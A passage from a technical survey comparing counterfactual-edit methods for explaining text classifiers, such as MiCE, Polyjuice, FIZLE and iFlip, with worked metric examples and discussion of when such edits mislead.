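CLOSS needs full access to the classifier, which must be built on a pretrained language model. BERT-Attack, another method in the comparison, needs only the classifier's outputs, because it finds important words by removing them and measuring how the output changes. Without its usual constraints, BERT-Attack failed on 6.3% of the reviews with the RoBERTa classifier, slightly less often than HotFlip. With a BERT classifier, it failed on 22.2%, compared with 4.5% for HotFlip and 4.1% for CLOSS. Access to gradients thus made a large difference with the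 BERT classifier but little with RoBERTa.

CLOSS can only substitute tokens, so it can't delete "not" to turn "not good" into "good". Pope and Fern found that it sometimes changed a sentiment phrase into non-words, possibly because it couldn't delete the phrase. They also tested a simpler version that skips the embedding optimisation and takes its candidates from the original text. Its edits read more naturally, judging by another language model's scores, but it failed on 7.3% of the reviews, compared with 4.2% for full CLOSS. McAleese and Keane used this simpler version in their comparison of methods.

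### MiCE: masking a passage and refilling it

Some edits need several new words at once. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) gives an example from a reading test. A letter to a woman named Ann tells her that her hosts will meet her at the train station, and the model answers that she will travel by train. To change the answer to "on foot", MiCE replaces "the train station" with "your home on foot". A different target answer, such as "by car", would require a different edit.

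MiCE uses a separate model, the editor, to write the new text. The editor is a version of T5, a language model trained to fill gaps of any length in text. In one example from the paper, a film review praises a war film's characters and acting, mentions "a slew of comic moments", and ends with the rating 7/10. The classifier, a RoBERTa model, labels the review positive.

1. **Train the editor.** This happens once for each task. For every training review, MiCE computes the gradient of the label's logit and adds up its absolute values for each token. It hides the 20% to 55% of tokens with the largest totals, puts the label in front of the review, and trains T5 to restore the hidden text. T5 thereby learns which words go with which label, including that negative reviews tend to end in low ratings.
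2. **Mask the review.** The target label here is "negative". MiCE again uses the gradient to choose the tokens to hide. They must have included the rating, since MiCE changes only hidden text.
3. **Fill the gaps.** The editor receives the masked review with "negative" in front of it and writes 15 versions.
4. **Run the classifier on every version.** A binary search adjusts how much of the text to hide, between 0% and 55%, to find a small share that still changes the label. MiCE tries four shares in each round. If no version gets the target label, it keeps the three most promising versions and edits them further, for up to three rounds.

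The edit that MiCE returned changed the rating from 7/10 to 4/10 and kept all the praise. The classifier labelled the edited review negative, so its label for this review depended on the rating, and the praise was not enough to keep the label positive once the rating changed.

Ross and colleagues then checked whether this was a pattern. In 902 reviews for which MiCE had found very small edits, they looked for tokens that it removed or inserted unusually often. Edits that made the label negative tended to remove 10/10, 8/10 and 7/10. Edits that made it positive tended to remove 4/10 and insert words such as "excellent". A developer who wants a classifier to judge the writing would probably want to remove numerical ratings from the training data.

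Putting the label in front of the text makes MiCE's edits much smaller. When Ross and colleagues left it out of both training and editing, MiCE still changed the classifier's answer for 99.4% of the reviews, but its edits grew from 17% to 37% of the review's length. Using T5 without further training had a similar effect. A long enough search will nearly always find an edit that changes the answer, and a good editor mainly makes that edit smaller.

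Masking such large parts of a text also causes problems for T5, which was originally trained with only 15% of the text hidden. When there were many gaps, T5's output sometimes became incoherent after the 28th, so Ross and colleagues merged gaps that were only one or two tokens apart.

MiCE needs the classifier's gradients to choose the masks and its outputs to test the edits. The first round runs the classifier up to 60 times and each of the two later rounds up to 180 times, so a full search can take 420 runs. The editor writes a new text for each run. Editing a review of about 230 tokens took 15 seconds on average. At that speed, 5,000 reviews take about 21 hours.

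Despite its name, MiCE doesn't guarantee a minimal edit. In the letter to Ann, it also changed "Our town is small" to "Our house is small", which may have been unnecessary. Fernández-Loría and colleagues count an edit as a counterfactual explanation only if no smaller part of it would have changed the model's prediction. We could check whether the change to "house" was needed by restoring "town" and running the model once more. Checking every part of a larger edit is harder, because an edit with ten separate changes has over a thousand subsets.

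The edit is also not unique, in real classifiers as well as in the toy model. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits to 76 film reviews with edits by people that also changed the classifier's answer. MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. This isn't a fault in MiCE, because people were trying to change the review's real sentiment, while MiCE searches for edits that change the classifier's label.

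### Polyjuice: writing edits first and testing them later

HotFlip, CLOSS and MiCE all run the classifier being explained while they search for edits. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) separates writing edits from testing them. A version of GPT-2, an early next-token model, writes the edits without any information from the classifier. People can then pick the edits that suit their purpose.

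To train it, Wu and colleagues collected 186,451 pairs of similar sentences and used a program to label each pair with the kind of change between them. These labels, called control codes, cover eight kinds of change:

| Control code | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Negation | Adds or removes a "not" or similar word |
| Quantifier | Changes an amount, such as "a dog" to "three dogs" |
| Lexical | Swaps one word or noun phrase, such as "embraced" for "attacked" |
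| Resemantic | Replaces a short phrase |
| Insert | Adds a short phrase |
| Delete | Removes a short phrase |
| Shuffle | Moves or swaps parts of the sentence |
| Restructure | Changes the grammar, for instance from passive to active |

The editor takes a sentence such as "It is great for kids", followed by a code for the type of edit and a copy of the sentence with blanks in it. If the code is negation and the blanks are before "great" and in place of "kids", the editor might fill in "not" and "children". If the user leaves out the code or the blanks, the editor generates them. A filter then removes an edit if GPT-2 gives it a much lower probability than the original sentence.

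Training Polyjuice took about eight hours. The same editor can then be used with any number of classifiers, and testing an edit takes one forward pass. Polyjuice needs no gradients from the classifier, and Madsen and colleagues class it as a black-box method.

The disadvantage is that the editor writes the same edits whatever the classifier does. Compare the toy model with a model that looks only at negation:

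$$B = 2n$$

The toy model and B both give "not good" a score of −2. An editor that relies only on knowledge of English could reasonably try to make the phrase more positive by deleting "not" or by replacing "good" with "bad". Deleting "not" changes both models' answers, but replacing "good" with "bad" changes only the toy model's, because B ignores the sentiment word and still scores the phrase −2. We therefore have to run the classifier on an edit to know whether it explains the classifier's answer.

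Many of Polyjuice's edits are not meant to change the answer. When crowdworkers labelled them for three tasks, between 40% and 63% had the same correct label as the original sentence. Wu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because an edit that leaves the prediction unchanged can still be informative. One of their classifiers classified two questions about helping a depressed friend as duplicates, with 98.2% confidence. Changing "help" to "find" in one of them made it a different question, but the classifier's prediction stayed the same. Such an edit reveals a mistake that a search for changed predictions would miss, although it isn't a counterfactual explanation.

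Replacing "friend" with "woman" changed the classifier's answer, even though SHAP had given "friend" a low score. Wu and colleagues found examples like this by using SHAP scores to predict how much each edit would affect the classifier's output, then selecting the edits where the prediction was most wrong. Polyjuice writes the edits without input from the classifier, which only affects which ones people see.

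*TIGTEC* (2023) argues that Polyjuice doesn't generalise because it needs pairs of original and edited texts for training, which not every classification task has. This is partly fair. Polyjuice can edit a sentence for a new task without new pairs, because its codes describe general changes to English. But it has no code for moving an article from "sport" to "business", and Wu and colleagues themselves suspect that it lacks the domain knowledge to find the changes that matter in some tasks.

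*TIGTEC* also describes a controlled generation approach that does use the classifier. It alters the internal vectors of a text-generating model such as BART until the classifier gives the generated text a different label.

### FIZLE: asking a language model for an edit

Large language models can write counterfactual edits without special training. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) tested two versions of this approach, called FIZLE. The naive version prompts a model such as GPT-4o to write a counterfactual. The guided version first prompts the model to identify the important words in the text, then to change as few of them as possible.

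The guided version stayed closer to the original in meaning, but the naive version changed the classifier's answer more often, which makes sense because a model free to rewrite the whole text has more ways to change the label. The choice of language model also mattered. Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters made very large edits, and *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* reports that they also produced unrelated, low-quality text that didn't follow the instructions.

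In the guided version, the prompted language model picks the "important words", and these may not be the words the classifier depends on. Given the film review that MiCE edited, a language model might well pick the adjectives, even though changing the rating was enough to flip the classifier's answer. McAleese and Keane found that edits from prompted models read well but often failed to change the classifier's answer.

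Prompting takes one or two calls to a language model per edit, and one run of the classifier to test the result. Retrying failed edits helps less than the success rate suggests, because the attempts aren't independent. If they were, and half of all edits worked, two attempts would be enough on average, far fewer than the hundreds of runs in a MiCE search. But if a classifier relies on the rating and the language model keeps rewriting the adjectives, ten attempts may fail for the same reason.

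Later methods therefore give the language model some information about the classifier. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, combine prompting with feedback from the classifier to get edits that change its answer. FitCF and iFlip also draw on attribution scores. (The prompted model can even be the one whose answer needs explaining, which brings problems of its own.)

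Hamman and colleagues used the edits as training data to teach a small model to copy a large one from very few examples. A small model trained on four film reviews and their four edits scored over ten percentage points higher than one trained on eight original reviews by the same method. This is good evidence that tested edits contain information about a classifier that ordinary examples don't.

Their explanation is that counterfactuals lie close to the boundary between two labels and so show where it runs, which is only roughly true for text. In the toy model, the boundary is at a score of 0, but both one-word edits move the score from −2 to +2, so the edited text is as far from the boundary as the original. Changing "I loved the movie" to "I hated the movie" probably does the same in a real classifier. A one-word edit may be the smallest anyone can write and still change the output a lot.

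### Editing the representation instead of the text

Sometimes no edit produces a suitable counterfactual. To test whether a classifier treats men and women differently, someone might want a biography that is identical except for the person's gender. But details such as schools, clubs and military service may also hint at gender, and it isn't clear which of them should change.

Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, avoid writing a new text by changing the vector that represents the whole text inside the model. They split this vector into a part x^∥, which a linear model could use to predict the attribute, and a remainder x^⊥, which it couldn't. They keep the remainder and replace the other part with

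$$x^{\parallel}_{\text{new}} = W(z)\,x^{\perp} + b(z)$$

Here z is the new value of the attribute, such as "female", and W(z) and b(z) come from a linear regression on texts that have that value. The new vector is therefore typical of otherwise similar texts about women.

This method requires access to the model's internal vectors and a set of texts with known values of the attribute. It takes very little computation because there is no search and no editor to train. The classifier is used only at the end, when its final layers are run on the new vector to see whether the answer changes.

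This method produces no edited text, so the result is not a counterfactual explanation in the usual sense. It is also narrower, because the analyst has to name the attribute in advance, whereas a search like MiCE's can turn up a film rating that nobody had thought to ask about.

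## What makes a counterfactual edit good, and how is that measured?

Suppose a classifier labels "I loved the movie" positive, and three editors try to change that label. The first writes "I liked the movie", which stays close to the original but is still labeled positive. The second writes "I hated the movie". The third writes "It was a waste of time", which changes the label but keeps none of the original words. Most people would pick "I hated the movie" as the best explanation because it changes the label, stays close to the original and reads naturally. Researchers measure these qualities separately, and on several of the measures one of the worse edits scores better.

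### The usual formulas, on one pair of sentences

Let x be "I loved the movie" and x′ be "I hated the movie". The flip rate measures validity over a set of N such pairs:

$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i) \neq f(x'_i)\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the classifier f gives the two texts different labels and 0 otherwise, so this pair counts as 1. Ross and colleagues count an edit only if it gets the intended label, which is stricter when there are more than two labels.

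*CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024), a benchmark for counterfactual editors, also measures how much the probability of the target label rises. If the target label is "negative" and the classifier's probability for it goes from 0.05 to 0.90, the change is 0.85.

The usual measure of minimality is the Levenshtein distance d, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Ross and colleagues count words and divide by the length of the original:

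$$\frac{d(x, x')}{|x|} = \frac{1}{4} = 0.25$$

Some papers report similarity, calculated as one minus a normalised distance. The distance also depends on the unit, since the same edit changes only 3 of 17 characters, or 0.18.

Fluency is usually perplexity, which comes from the probabilities that a language model such as GPT-2 gives each token after the ones before it:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x') = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\Big)$$

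Suppose the four words of "I loved the movie" have probabilities of 1/20, 1/100, 1/5 and 1/16. Their product is 1/160,000, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 160,000, which is 20. If "hated" is half as likely as "loved" and the other probabilities stay the same, the edit's perplexity is 23.8.

Ross and colleagues instead divide the edited text's language-model loss by the original's, and aim for a ratio of 1. They compute the loss by hiding one token at a time and having T5 predict it from the words on both sides. If we simplify by using the logarithms of the perplexities above as the losses, the ratio is 3.17/3.00, or 1.06.

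Semantic similarity compares meanings instead of words. An encoder turns each text into a vector e, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\mathrm{SS}(x, x') = \frac{e(x)\cdot e(x')}{\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert e(x')\rVert}$$

Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers, but a simplified one might produce just two, for topic and sentiment. If it represents "I loved the movie" as (2, 1) and "I hated the movie" as (2, −1), their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

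Diversity is the average distance between edits of the same text, so measuring it requires at least two edits. For example, the edits "I hated the movie" and "I loathed the movie" differ by one word, so their diversity is 1.

Researchers also ask people to rate edits. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) used six-point scales to rate whether an edit sufficiently explains the model's decision, shows how to reach a different outcome, and makes a realistic change. The study had only three raters and ten news articles, so its results are weak evidence. Raters who see only texts and labels also can't know what the model relied on, so their ratings measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

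### How to get a good score with a bad edit

Here are the three edits from the start of this section, with the same kind of invented probabilities and vectors:

| Edit | Changes the label? | Normalised distance | Perplexity | Loss ratio | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I liked the movie | No | 0.25 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| I hated the movie | Yes | 0.25 | 23.8 | 1.06 | 0.60 |
| It was a waste of time | Yes | 1.50 | 6.3 | 0.62 | 0.32 |

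In every column, another edit matches or beats "I hated the movie". The complete rewrite flips the label just as well and has by far the lowest perplexity, because "a waste of time" is a stock phrase. The edit that fails to flip the label has the highest semantic similarity, because turning a good review into a bad one requires changing its meaning.

The distance of 1.50 is correct. Ross and colleagues describe their measure as running from 0 to 1, but it divides by the original's length, so a long enough edit scores above 1. *FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 2.10 for one set of edited news articles, which means the editor was writing new articles.

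The same paper shows why low perplexity is a poor target. The original film-review sentences had a perplexity of about 310, while some sets of edits scored between 150 and 165. Real reviewers write odd sentences, so a language model can get a better score by smoothing them out, even though this moves the edit further from the original. The loss ratio is a better measure because it penalises blandness as well as gibberish, provided readers treat 0.62 as being as suspicious as 1.38, since both are equally far from 1.

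Diversity is even easier to raise. Replacing "I loathed the movie" with "It was a waste of time" as the second edit raises diversity from 1 to 6. In CEval, diversity and distance had a correlation of 0.93. Nguyen and colleagues also raised Llama 2's temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, from 0.2 to 1.0. Diversity rose from 28 to 62 tokens, while the flip rate rose only from 0.68 to 0.70.

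The average distance also depends on which edits are counted. CEval's main results include only edits that changed the label, and Llama 2's edits to film reviews average 73.9 tokens on that basis. A second table, which appears to cover the same edits, gives 58.0. If that figure includes failed edits, which seems likely, the failures changed only about 21 tokens on average. Including failures makes a model that changes too little look as if it makes minimal edits, and excluding them hides how often it failed, so the distance is hard to interpret without the flip rate.

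### Five methods on one classifier

McAleese and Keane compared five methods on the same two BERT classifiers, one trained on SST-2 and the other on QNLI. SST-2 consists of short sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Each QNLI example pairs a question with a sentence, and the classifier decides whether the sentence contains the answer. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset.

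HotFlip and the simpler version of CLOSS used the classifier's gradients and could replace at most 30% of the tokens. Polyjuice used its negation code on SST-2 and chose its own codes on QNLI. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the edits for both versions of FIZLE. The table gives the flip rate, the mean normalised Levenshtein similarity (higher means a smaller edit) and the median perplexity under GPT-2.

| Method | Flip rate, SST-2 | Flip rate, QNLI | Similarity, SST-2 | Similarity, QNLI | Perplexity, SST-2 | Perplexity, QNLI |
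|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 653 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 489 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 139 | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 277 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 312 | 80 |

McAleese and Keane conclude that white-box substitution reliably produces valid edits, while methods based on language models produce natural text that often fails to change the label. With 1,000 examples, the sampling error in a flip rate is about three percentage points at most, so chance doesn't explain the large gaps. But the conclusion fits CLOSS, which did well on both datasets, better than it fits HotFlip, which failed on 37% of the film reviews, far more than either version of FIZLE, the prompted model. Almost all of FIZLE's failures were on QNLI.

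Polyjuice had a low perplexity of 139 on SST-2, but its similarity was only 0.53. McAleese and Keane attribute the low perplexity to heavy rewriting. Polyjuice also suited QNLI poorly, because it often wrote only a question and the researchers had to add the second sentence back.

McAleese and Keane suggest that GPT-4-Turbo did so much worse on QNLI because, on some tasks, nobody can tell which tokens matter to a classifier without its gradients. That is plausible, but a low flip rate can result from a bad classifier as well as from bad edits. For example, changing "Jane Smith directed the film" to "Nobody knows who directed the film" removes the answer to the question "Who directed the film?" A classifier that mostly looks for shared words might still decide that the answer is there, and the sensible edit would then be counted as a failure. To find out how often this happened, people would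 have had to label the edits.

### Edits by people as a yardstick

In CEval, Nguyen and colleagues compared human edits with those of MiCE, Llama 2 with one example in its prompt, GBDA and CREST. They used 488 film reviews that both experts and crowdworkers had edited to reverse the sentiment, and a BERT classifier with 89% accuracy. GBDA is an adversarial attack that is also designed to keep the text fluent. CREST masks and refills text as MiCE does, but trains a separate model to choose what to mask. GPT-3.5 rated grammar, cohesiveness and fluency from 1 to 5, and the last column shows the average of the three ratings.

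| Editor | Tested edits on this classifier? | Flip rate | Tokens changed | Perplexity | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | Yes | 1.00 | 38.5 | 62.1 | 2.77 |
| GBDA | Yes | 0.97 | 46.1 | 84.1 | 2.30 |
| CREST | No | 0.71 | 70.5 | 44.7 | 2.27 |
| Llama 2 | No | 0.70 | 73.9 | 41.3 | 3.14 |
| Experts | No | 0.81 | 29.3 | 56.2 | 2.96 |
| Crowdworkers | No | 0.85 | 25.0 | 52.4 | 2.93 |

The people's flip rates look low for edits that Nguyen and colleagues treat as the gold standard, and they put this down to limitations of the classifier. A short calculation supports them. If the classifier is right 89% of the time on both the original and the edited reviews, and its errors are independent, a perfect edit changes its answer only when it gets both texts right or both wrong:

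$$0.89^2 + 0.11^2 \approx 0.80$$

So an editor who always reversed the true sentiment would score about 0.80, close to what people got. MiCE can reach 1.00 only because it keeps searching until this particular classifier changes its prediction. Explaining the classifier requires this, but a perfect flip rate doesn't show that the edits make sense to people.

CREST's results are the best argument against relying on perplexity. Its edits have lower perplexity than human-written edits but the lowest text quality in the table. For example, one edit calls a film a "quantum-sensical thriller".

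The quality ratings are also biased, since GPT-3.5 rated Llama 2's text above everything people wrote. Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave higher scores overall but ranked the editors almost identically, so switching to another language model doesn't remove the bias. In *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 gives higher ratings to its own edits. They suspect its safety training causes this, because its edits contain no harmful content.

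CEval also treats a larger change in probability as better, which is debatable. MiCE flips the label more often than GBDA but changes the probability less, by 0.91 against 0.96, because some of its edits stop close to the boundary between the labels. The other editors, including people, mostly moved the classifier from near certainty of one label to near certainty of the other. Stopping near the boundary is an advantage for someone who wants the smallest change that flips the label.

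The gap between editors was wider on SNLI, where each example has two sentences and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. MiCE changed the classifier's answer 85% of the time, crowdworkers 75%, and Llama 2 only 39%.

### What newer generators have changed

Both comparisons suggest letting a language model write the edit but testing it on the classifier before accepting it. iFlip, a method by Wang, Wang and Feldhus, does this, and if an edit fails, it sends the edit back to the language model with feedback for another attempt. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of words with high attribution scores, or the language model's own criticism of its edit.

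With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor, a BERT classifier to explain and written feedback, the results against naive FIZLE were:

| Dataset | FIZLE flip rate | iFlip flip rate | FIZLE semantic similarity | iFlip semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SNLI, editing the first sentence | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
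| SNLI, editing the second sentence | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

On film reviews, iFlip is better on both measures. On news topics, it flips more than twice as many labels, but its edits are much further from the original text, so part of the gain comes from bigger rewrites. On SNLI, it fails on roughly a third or more of the examples, even with a far stronger editor than the Llama 2 model in CEval.

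iFlip gets several attempts and FIZLE only one, so some of iFlip's improvement must come from retrying. Causal What-Ifs, another method in the comparison, also revises its edits repeatedly but gets no outside feedback. It reached 0.64 on news topics with the same language model, which suggests that feedback or early stopping accounts for much of the remaining gain. Stopping as soon as an edit works was important because further revisions sometimes undid it.

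### Whose label has to change?

In all of these results except those in *FITCF*, the flip rate measures how often edits change the label given by the classifier being explained. Other papers use a different classifier or ask people, and the three methods can give very different results for the same edit. When MiCE changed a review's rating from 7/10 to 4/10 and kept the praise, the classifier's label changed, but many readers would still call the review positive. In Polyjuice's question about "finding" a depressed friend, the edit changed the correct answer but not the classifier's. Checking both the classifier's label and a human's is necessary to detect the shortcut in the first case and the missed change in meaning in the second.

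Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. Five language models wrote edits with FIZLE and a similar method called FLARE. Fifteen models then labelled the edits, and 90 people labelled 45 edits from each model, method and dataset. These are the flip rates for the FIZLE edits by Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model:

| Judge | News topics | Film reviews | SNLI |
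|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | 31% | 87% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62% | 84% | 71% |
| Phi-4 | 67% | 93% | 67% |
| People | 80% | 62% | 100% |

For the same 45 news articles, the flip rate is 31% when a model labels them and 80% when people do. No simple correction would fix this difference, because model labels give a lower flip rate than human labels on news but a higher one on film reviews.

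*Truth or Twist?* recommends using a judge that has not been trained on the task and comes from a different model family than the editor. Such judges agreed with people most often, while BERT and RoBERTa models trained on the task agreed least often, even though they were generally the most accurate on the original texts. Even the best judge differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average.

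Wang, Nguyen and colleagues make clear that this advice is for people who want edits as training data, where the true label has to change. It does not apply to explanations. If the task-trained BERT is the model being explained, the edits have to be judged by BERT's label, however well another judge agrees with people.

The human figures may also be unreliable. Participants judged that the label had changed in 100% of the SNLI edits from all five models and both methods, which seems implausible for 450 machine-written edits. *Truth or Twist?* suggests that inserted keywords swayed them. The instructions may also have affected their answers, since they described the study as a test of how people simulate a model's behaviour but then asked for the most appropriate label. Agreement between participants was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

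The formula in the same paper compares the judge's label for the edit with the correct label for the original, rather than with the judge's own label for the original. If the judge mislabels a fifth of the original texts, an editor that changes nothing would therefore get a flip rate of 20%. Two judges can also have the same flip rate but disagree about every edit, if each counts flips on a different half of the texts.

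*FITCF* combines two models in a way that makes its results hard to use for explanation. Attribution scores for a BERT classifier determine which words the language model changes, but the same language model is then used to check whether the label changed. Llama 3 8B's 100% flip rate on film reviews means that Llama assigned a new label to all of its own edits. BERT's prediction might not have changed for some of them.

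### Checking an edit after the fact

Anyone with access to the classifier can determine whether an edit is valid by running the classifier on it once. This check works no matter how the edit was produced, so a bad editor can waste time but can't make a failed edit pass the check. IG has no check this decisive, because its scores can add up correctly even when the baseline is poor or the path is misleading.

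The check has to use the same model under the same conditions. For a chatbot, those conditions include the earlier messages in the conversation, so *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) measures validity both with and without them. If the chatbot picks its words at random, one run may not be enough.

Minimality is much harder to confirm. If distance means the number of words changed, a valid one-word swap is minimal, since the only smaller edit is no edit. But proving that a two-word edit to a 20-token review is minimal requires ruling out about a million single swaps, as well as every single insertion and deletion. Disproving minimality is easier, because it takes only one smaller edit that works.

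Published edit sizes depend on the search method as much as on the classifier. MiCE changed the label of every film review it tried, whether it chose its masks by gradient or at random, but the average edit covered 17% of the review with gradient masks and 26% with random ones. Someone who had only the random version might have concluded that a quarter of a review had to change before the label did. Even the 17% is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest edit that would work. In CEval, crowdworkers' successful edits averaged 25 tokens and MiCE's averaged 38.5, so a smaller edit than MiCE's probably existed for many of those reviews.

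## When do counterfactual edits mislead?

Running the classifier on an edited text shows whether the edit changes the label, but readers can still draw the wrong conclusion from a valid edit.

### Several edits can flip the same prediction

The survey by Madsen and colleagues illustrates several methods with one sentence, "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", which a classifier rates as positive with probability 0.91. The results are invented, but they show how much the edits for one prediction can differ.

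| Edited sentence | Method | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| the year's finest and most unforeseeable comedy | HotFlip | 0.08 |
| the best and most unpredictable comedy this year | SEA, which searches among paraphrases | 0.13 |
| the year's worst and least unpredictable comedy | Polyjuice | 0.11 |
| the year's worst and most predictable comedy | MiCE | 0.04 |

Someone who saw only the MiCE edit would probably think that the classifier looks for praise and criticism, as a person would, while someone who saw only the SEA edit would think that word order easily misleads it. Both impressions are partly right, since all four edits are valid, but neither reader can know what the other saw.

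One edit doesn't show whether other edits would also change the output, so whoever picks the edit has some influence over what the reader concludes. A lender that knows of ten changes that would each turn a refusal into an approval could show the applicant the one about income and leave out the one about postcode.

A partial remedy is to lock the words that the first edit changed and search again. If the second search succeeds, it has found another dependence. A failed search is weaker evidence that no other dependence exists, because a better search might have succeeded.

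### Edits can change more than they need to

The HotFlip edit in the table changes two words, but in the survey's example "finest" alone lowered the probability to 0.30 and flipped the label. "Unforeseeable" was therefore unnecessary, but a reader can't tell that from the final sentence alone.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with more changes. The original review is "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." Asked for minimal changes, the model writes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising," which replaces or removes seven of the eleven words. The label changes from negative to positive, but any of the three criticisms could have caused the original label.

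To find out, we can undo the changes one at a time and run the classifier after each:

1. Restore "dull": "The movie was dull, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising."
2. Restore "predictable" instead: "The movie was engaging, predictable, and pleasantly surprising."
3. Restore the last phrase instead: "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and failed to engage the audience."

Suppose only the third version goes back to negative. Then the last change was necessary, given the other two. To check whether it was also sufficient, we can make only that change to the original, which gives "The movie was dull, predictable, and pleasantly surprising." If the classifier labels this positive, we can drop the other two changes.

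The results are harder to interpret when the changes interact. All three versions can stay positive even when the changes matter, for example when the classifier needs any two of them. In that case, it helps to keep each successful restoration in place while trying the next, until no more changes can be undone without losing the positive label. This gives a smaller edit, but which two changes remain depends on the order of the restorations.

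Undoing single changes can also make every change look necessary when one would have been enough. Take "I don't think it isn't bad", which is a convoluted way of calling something bad. Changing all three parts gives "I think it is good". For a classifier that handles negation correctly, undoing any one change makes the sentence negative again:

- "I don't think it is good"
- "I think it isn't good"
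- "I think it is bad"

But undoing any two changes leaves a positive sentence, such as "I think it isn't bad". Each change is enough alone, which the test on single changes misses. With three changes, trying every partial edit takes only six runs, so it is worth doing. For larger edits, testing pairs as well as single changes would catch some of these cases.

Partial edits can also produce unnatural text. Few reviewers call a film engaging and then say that it failed to engage the audience. The classifier's label for such a sentence may be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary reviews, so a result that depends on one contradictory sentence deserves less trust.

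### The editor may have its own idea of the label

In 2018, Amazon found that a hiring system treated "women's chess club" on a résumé as a bad sign and "chess club" as a good one (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*). Suppose a similar system rejects a software job application from a biology graduate whose résumé lists "women's chess club". An editing model that has learned what employers usually want would probably change the degree to computer science. If the system then accepts the résumé, the edit is valid and the search stops. The applicant learns that changing the degree was enough, but not that deleting "women's" might also have been enough.

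The 2024 paper's main example is a similar change of degree, with Llama 2 as both the recruiter and the editor. It concludes that the biology degree was the reason for the rejection, provided that the edit is faithful. The edit supports only the weaker conclusion that the degree was one thing the answer depended on.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy criticise editors that are separate from the classifier for this reason. Such editors often learn from examples supplied by people, who can't see what the classifier relies on. Testing the edits on the classifier removes the ones that don't work, but it can't add an edit the editor never proposed. So an odd cue is most likely to stay hidden when the sensible edits also work.

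Some ways of scoring edits reward this bias. Kalyvas and colleagues measure the share of a model's changes that fall on words people had marked as evidence for the label, and treat a high share as a sign that the edits target relevant evidence. But if people had marked only the qualifications on the résumé, deleting "women's" would score zero, even if it was the most revealing edit. The score measures plausibility, so it can't show whether an edit changed something the model depends on.

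MiCE is less exposed to this problem because it uses the classifier's gradients to choose what to change, but its editor still only produces replacements it has learned to associate with the target label. Someone who already suspects a cue can test it directly, for example by deleting "women's" from many résumés and counting how often the answer changes.

### A flip may come from a mistake by the model

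In another of the survey's invented examples, a classifier gives "we never feel anything for these characters" a 0.95 probability of being negative. Changing "characters" to "people" lowers the probability to 0.03. The edited review is just as critical, so the new label is wrong.

The edit could mean that the classifier treats "people" as a word of praise, or that it made an error on this one sentence. Making the same swap in a hundred other negative reviews would help to tell the two apart. If many of the labels change, the classifier has a general problem with the word, but if none do, the edit explains very little beyond this sentence.

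Researchers often call an edit like this an adversarial example rather than a counterfactual. The survey by Madsen and colleagues draws the line by the true label, meaning the label that a careful person would give:

| | The model's label changes | The model's label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The true label changes** | Counterfactual | The model missed a real change |
| **The true label stays the same** | Adversarial example | The model correctly ignored the edit |

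The distinction is useful for making models more robust and for creating training data, but less so for explanation. Belonging to a women's chess club rather than a mixed one has no bearing on whether an applicant can write software. So if deleting "women's" changes the answer, the edit counts as adversarial under the table's definitions, even though it is what an auditor would want to find. The survey suggests that a flip caused by changing "women's" to "men's" may be more interesting than one caused by swapping two synonyms.

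The distinction also assumes that the model was right to begin with. In one of the example prompts from Kalyvas and colleagues, the model must decide whether "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" follows from "An animal is running outside". It answers yes, which is wrong, because the animal could be a horse. When "animal" becomes "cat", it answers no, which is right. The true label is "no" both before and after the edit, so the edit isn't a counterfactual by the survey's definition. It isn't an adversarial example either, because it corrects an error instead of causing one. The edit is still informative, because it suggests that the model accepts "animal" as a match for "dog" but doesn't accept "cat".

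Counterfactual explanations should therefore require a change in the model's label, but not in the true label. Requiring the edited text to be realistic keeps out typos and gibberish and still allows the women's chess club example. Keeping out typos and gibberish is also the best argument for requiring a new true label, but that requirement would exclude the chess club example.

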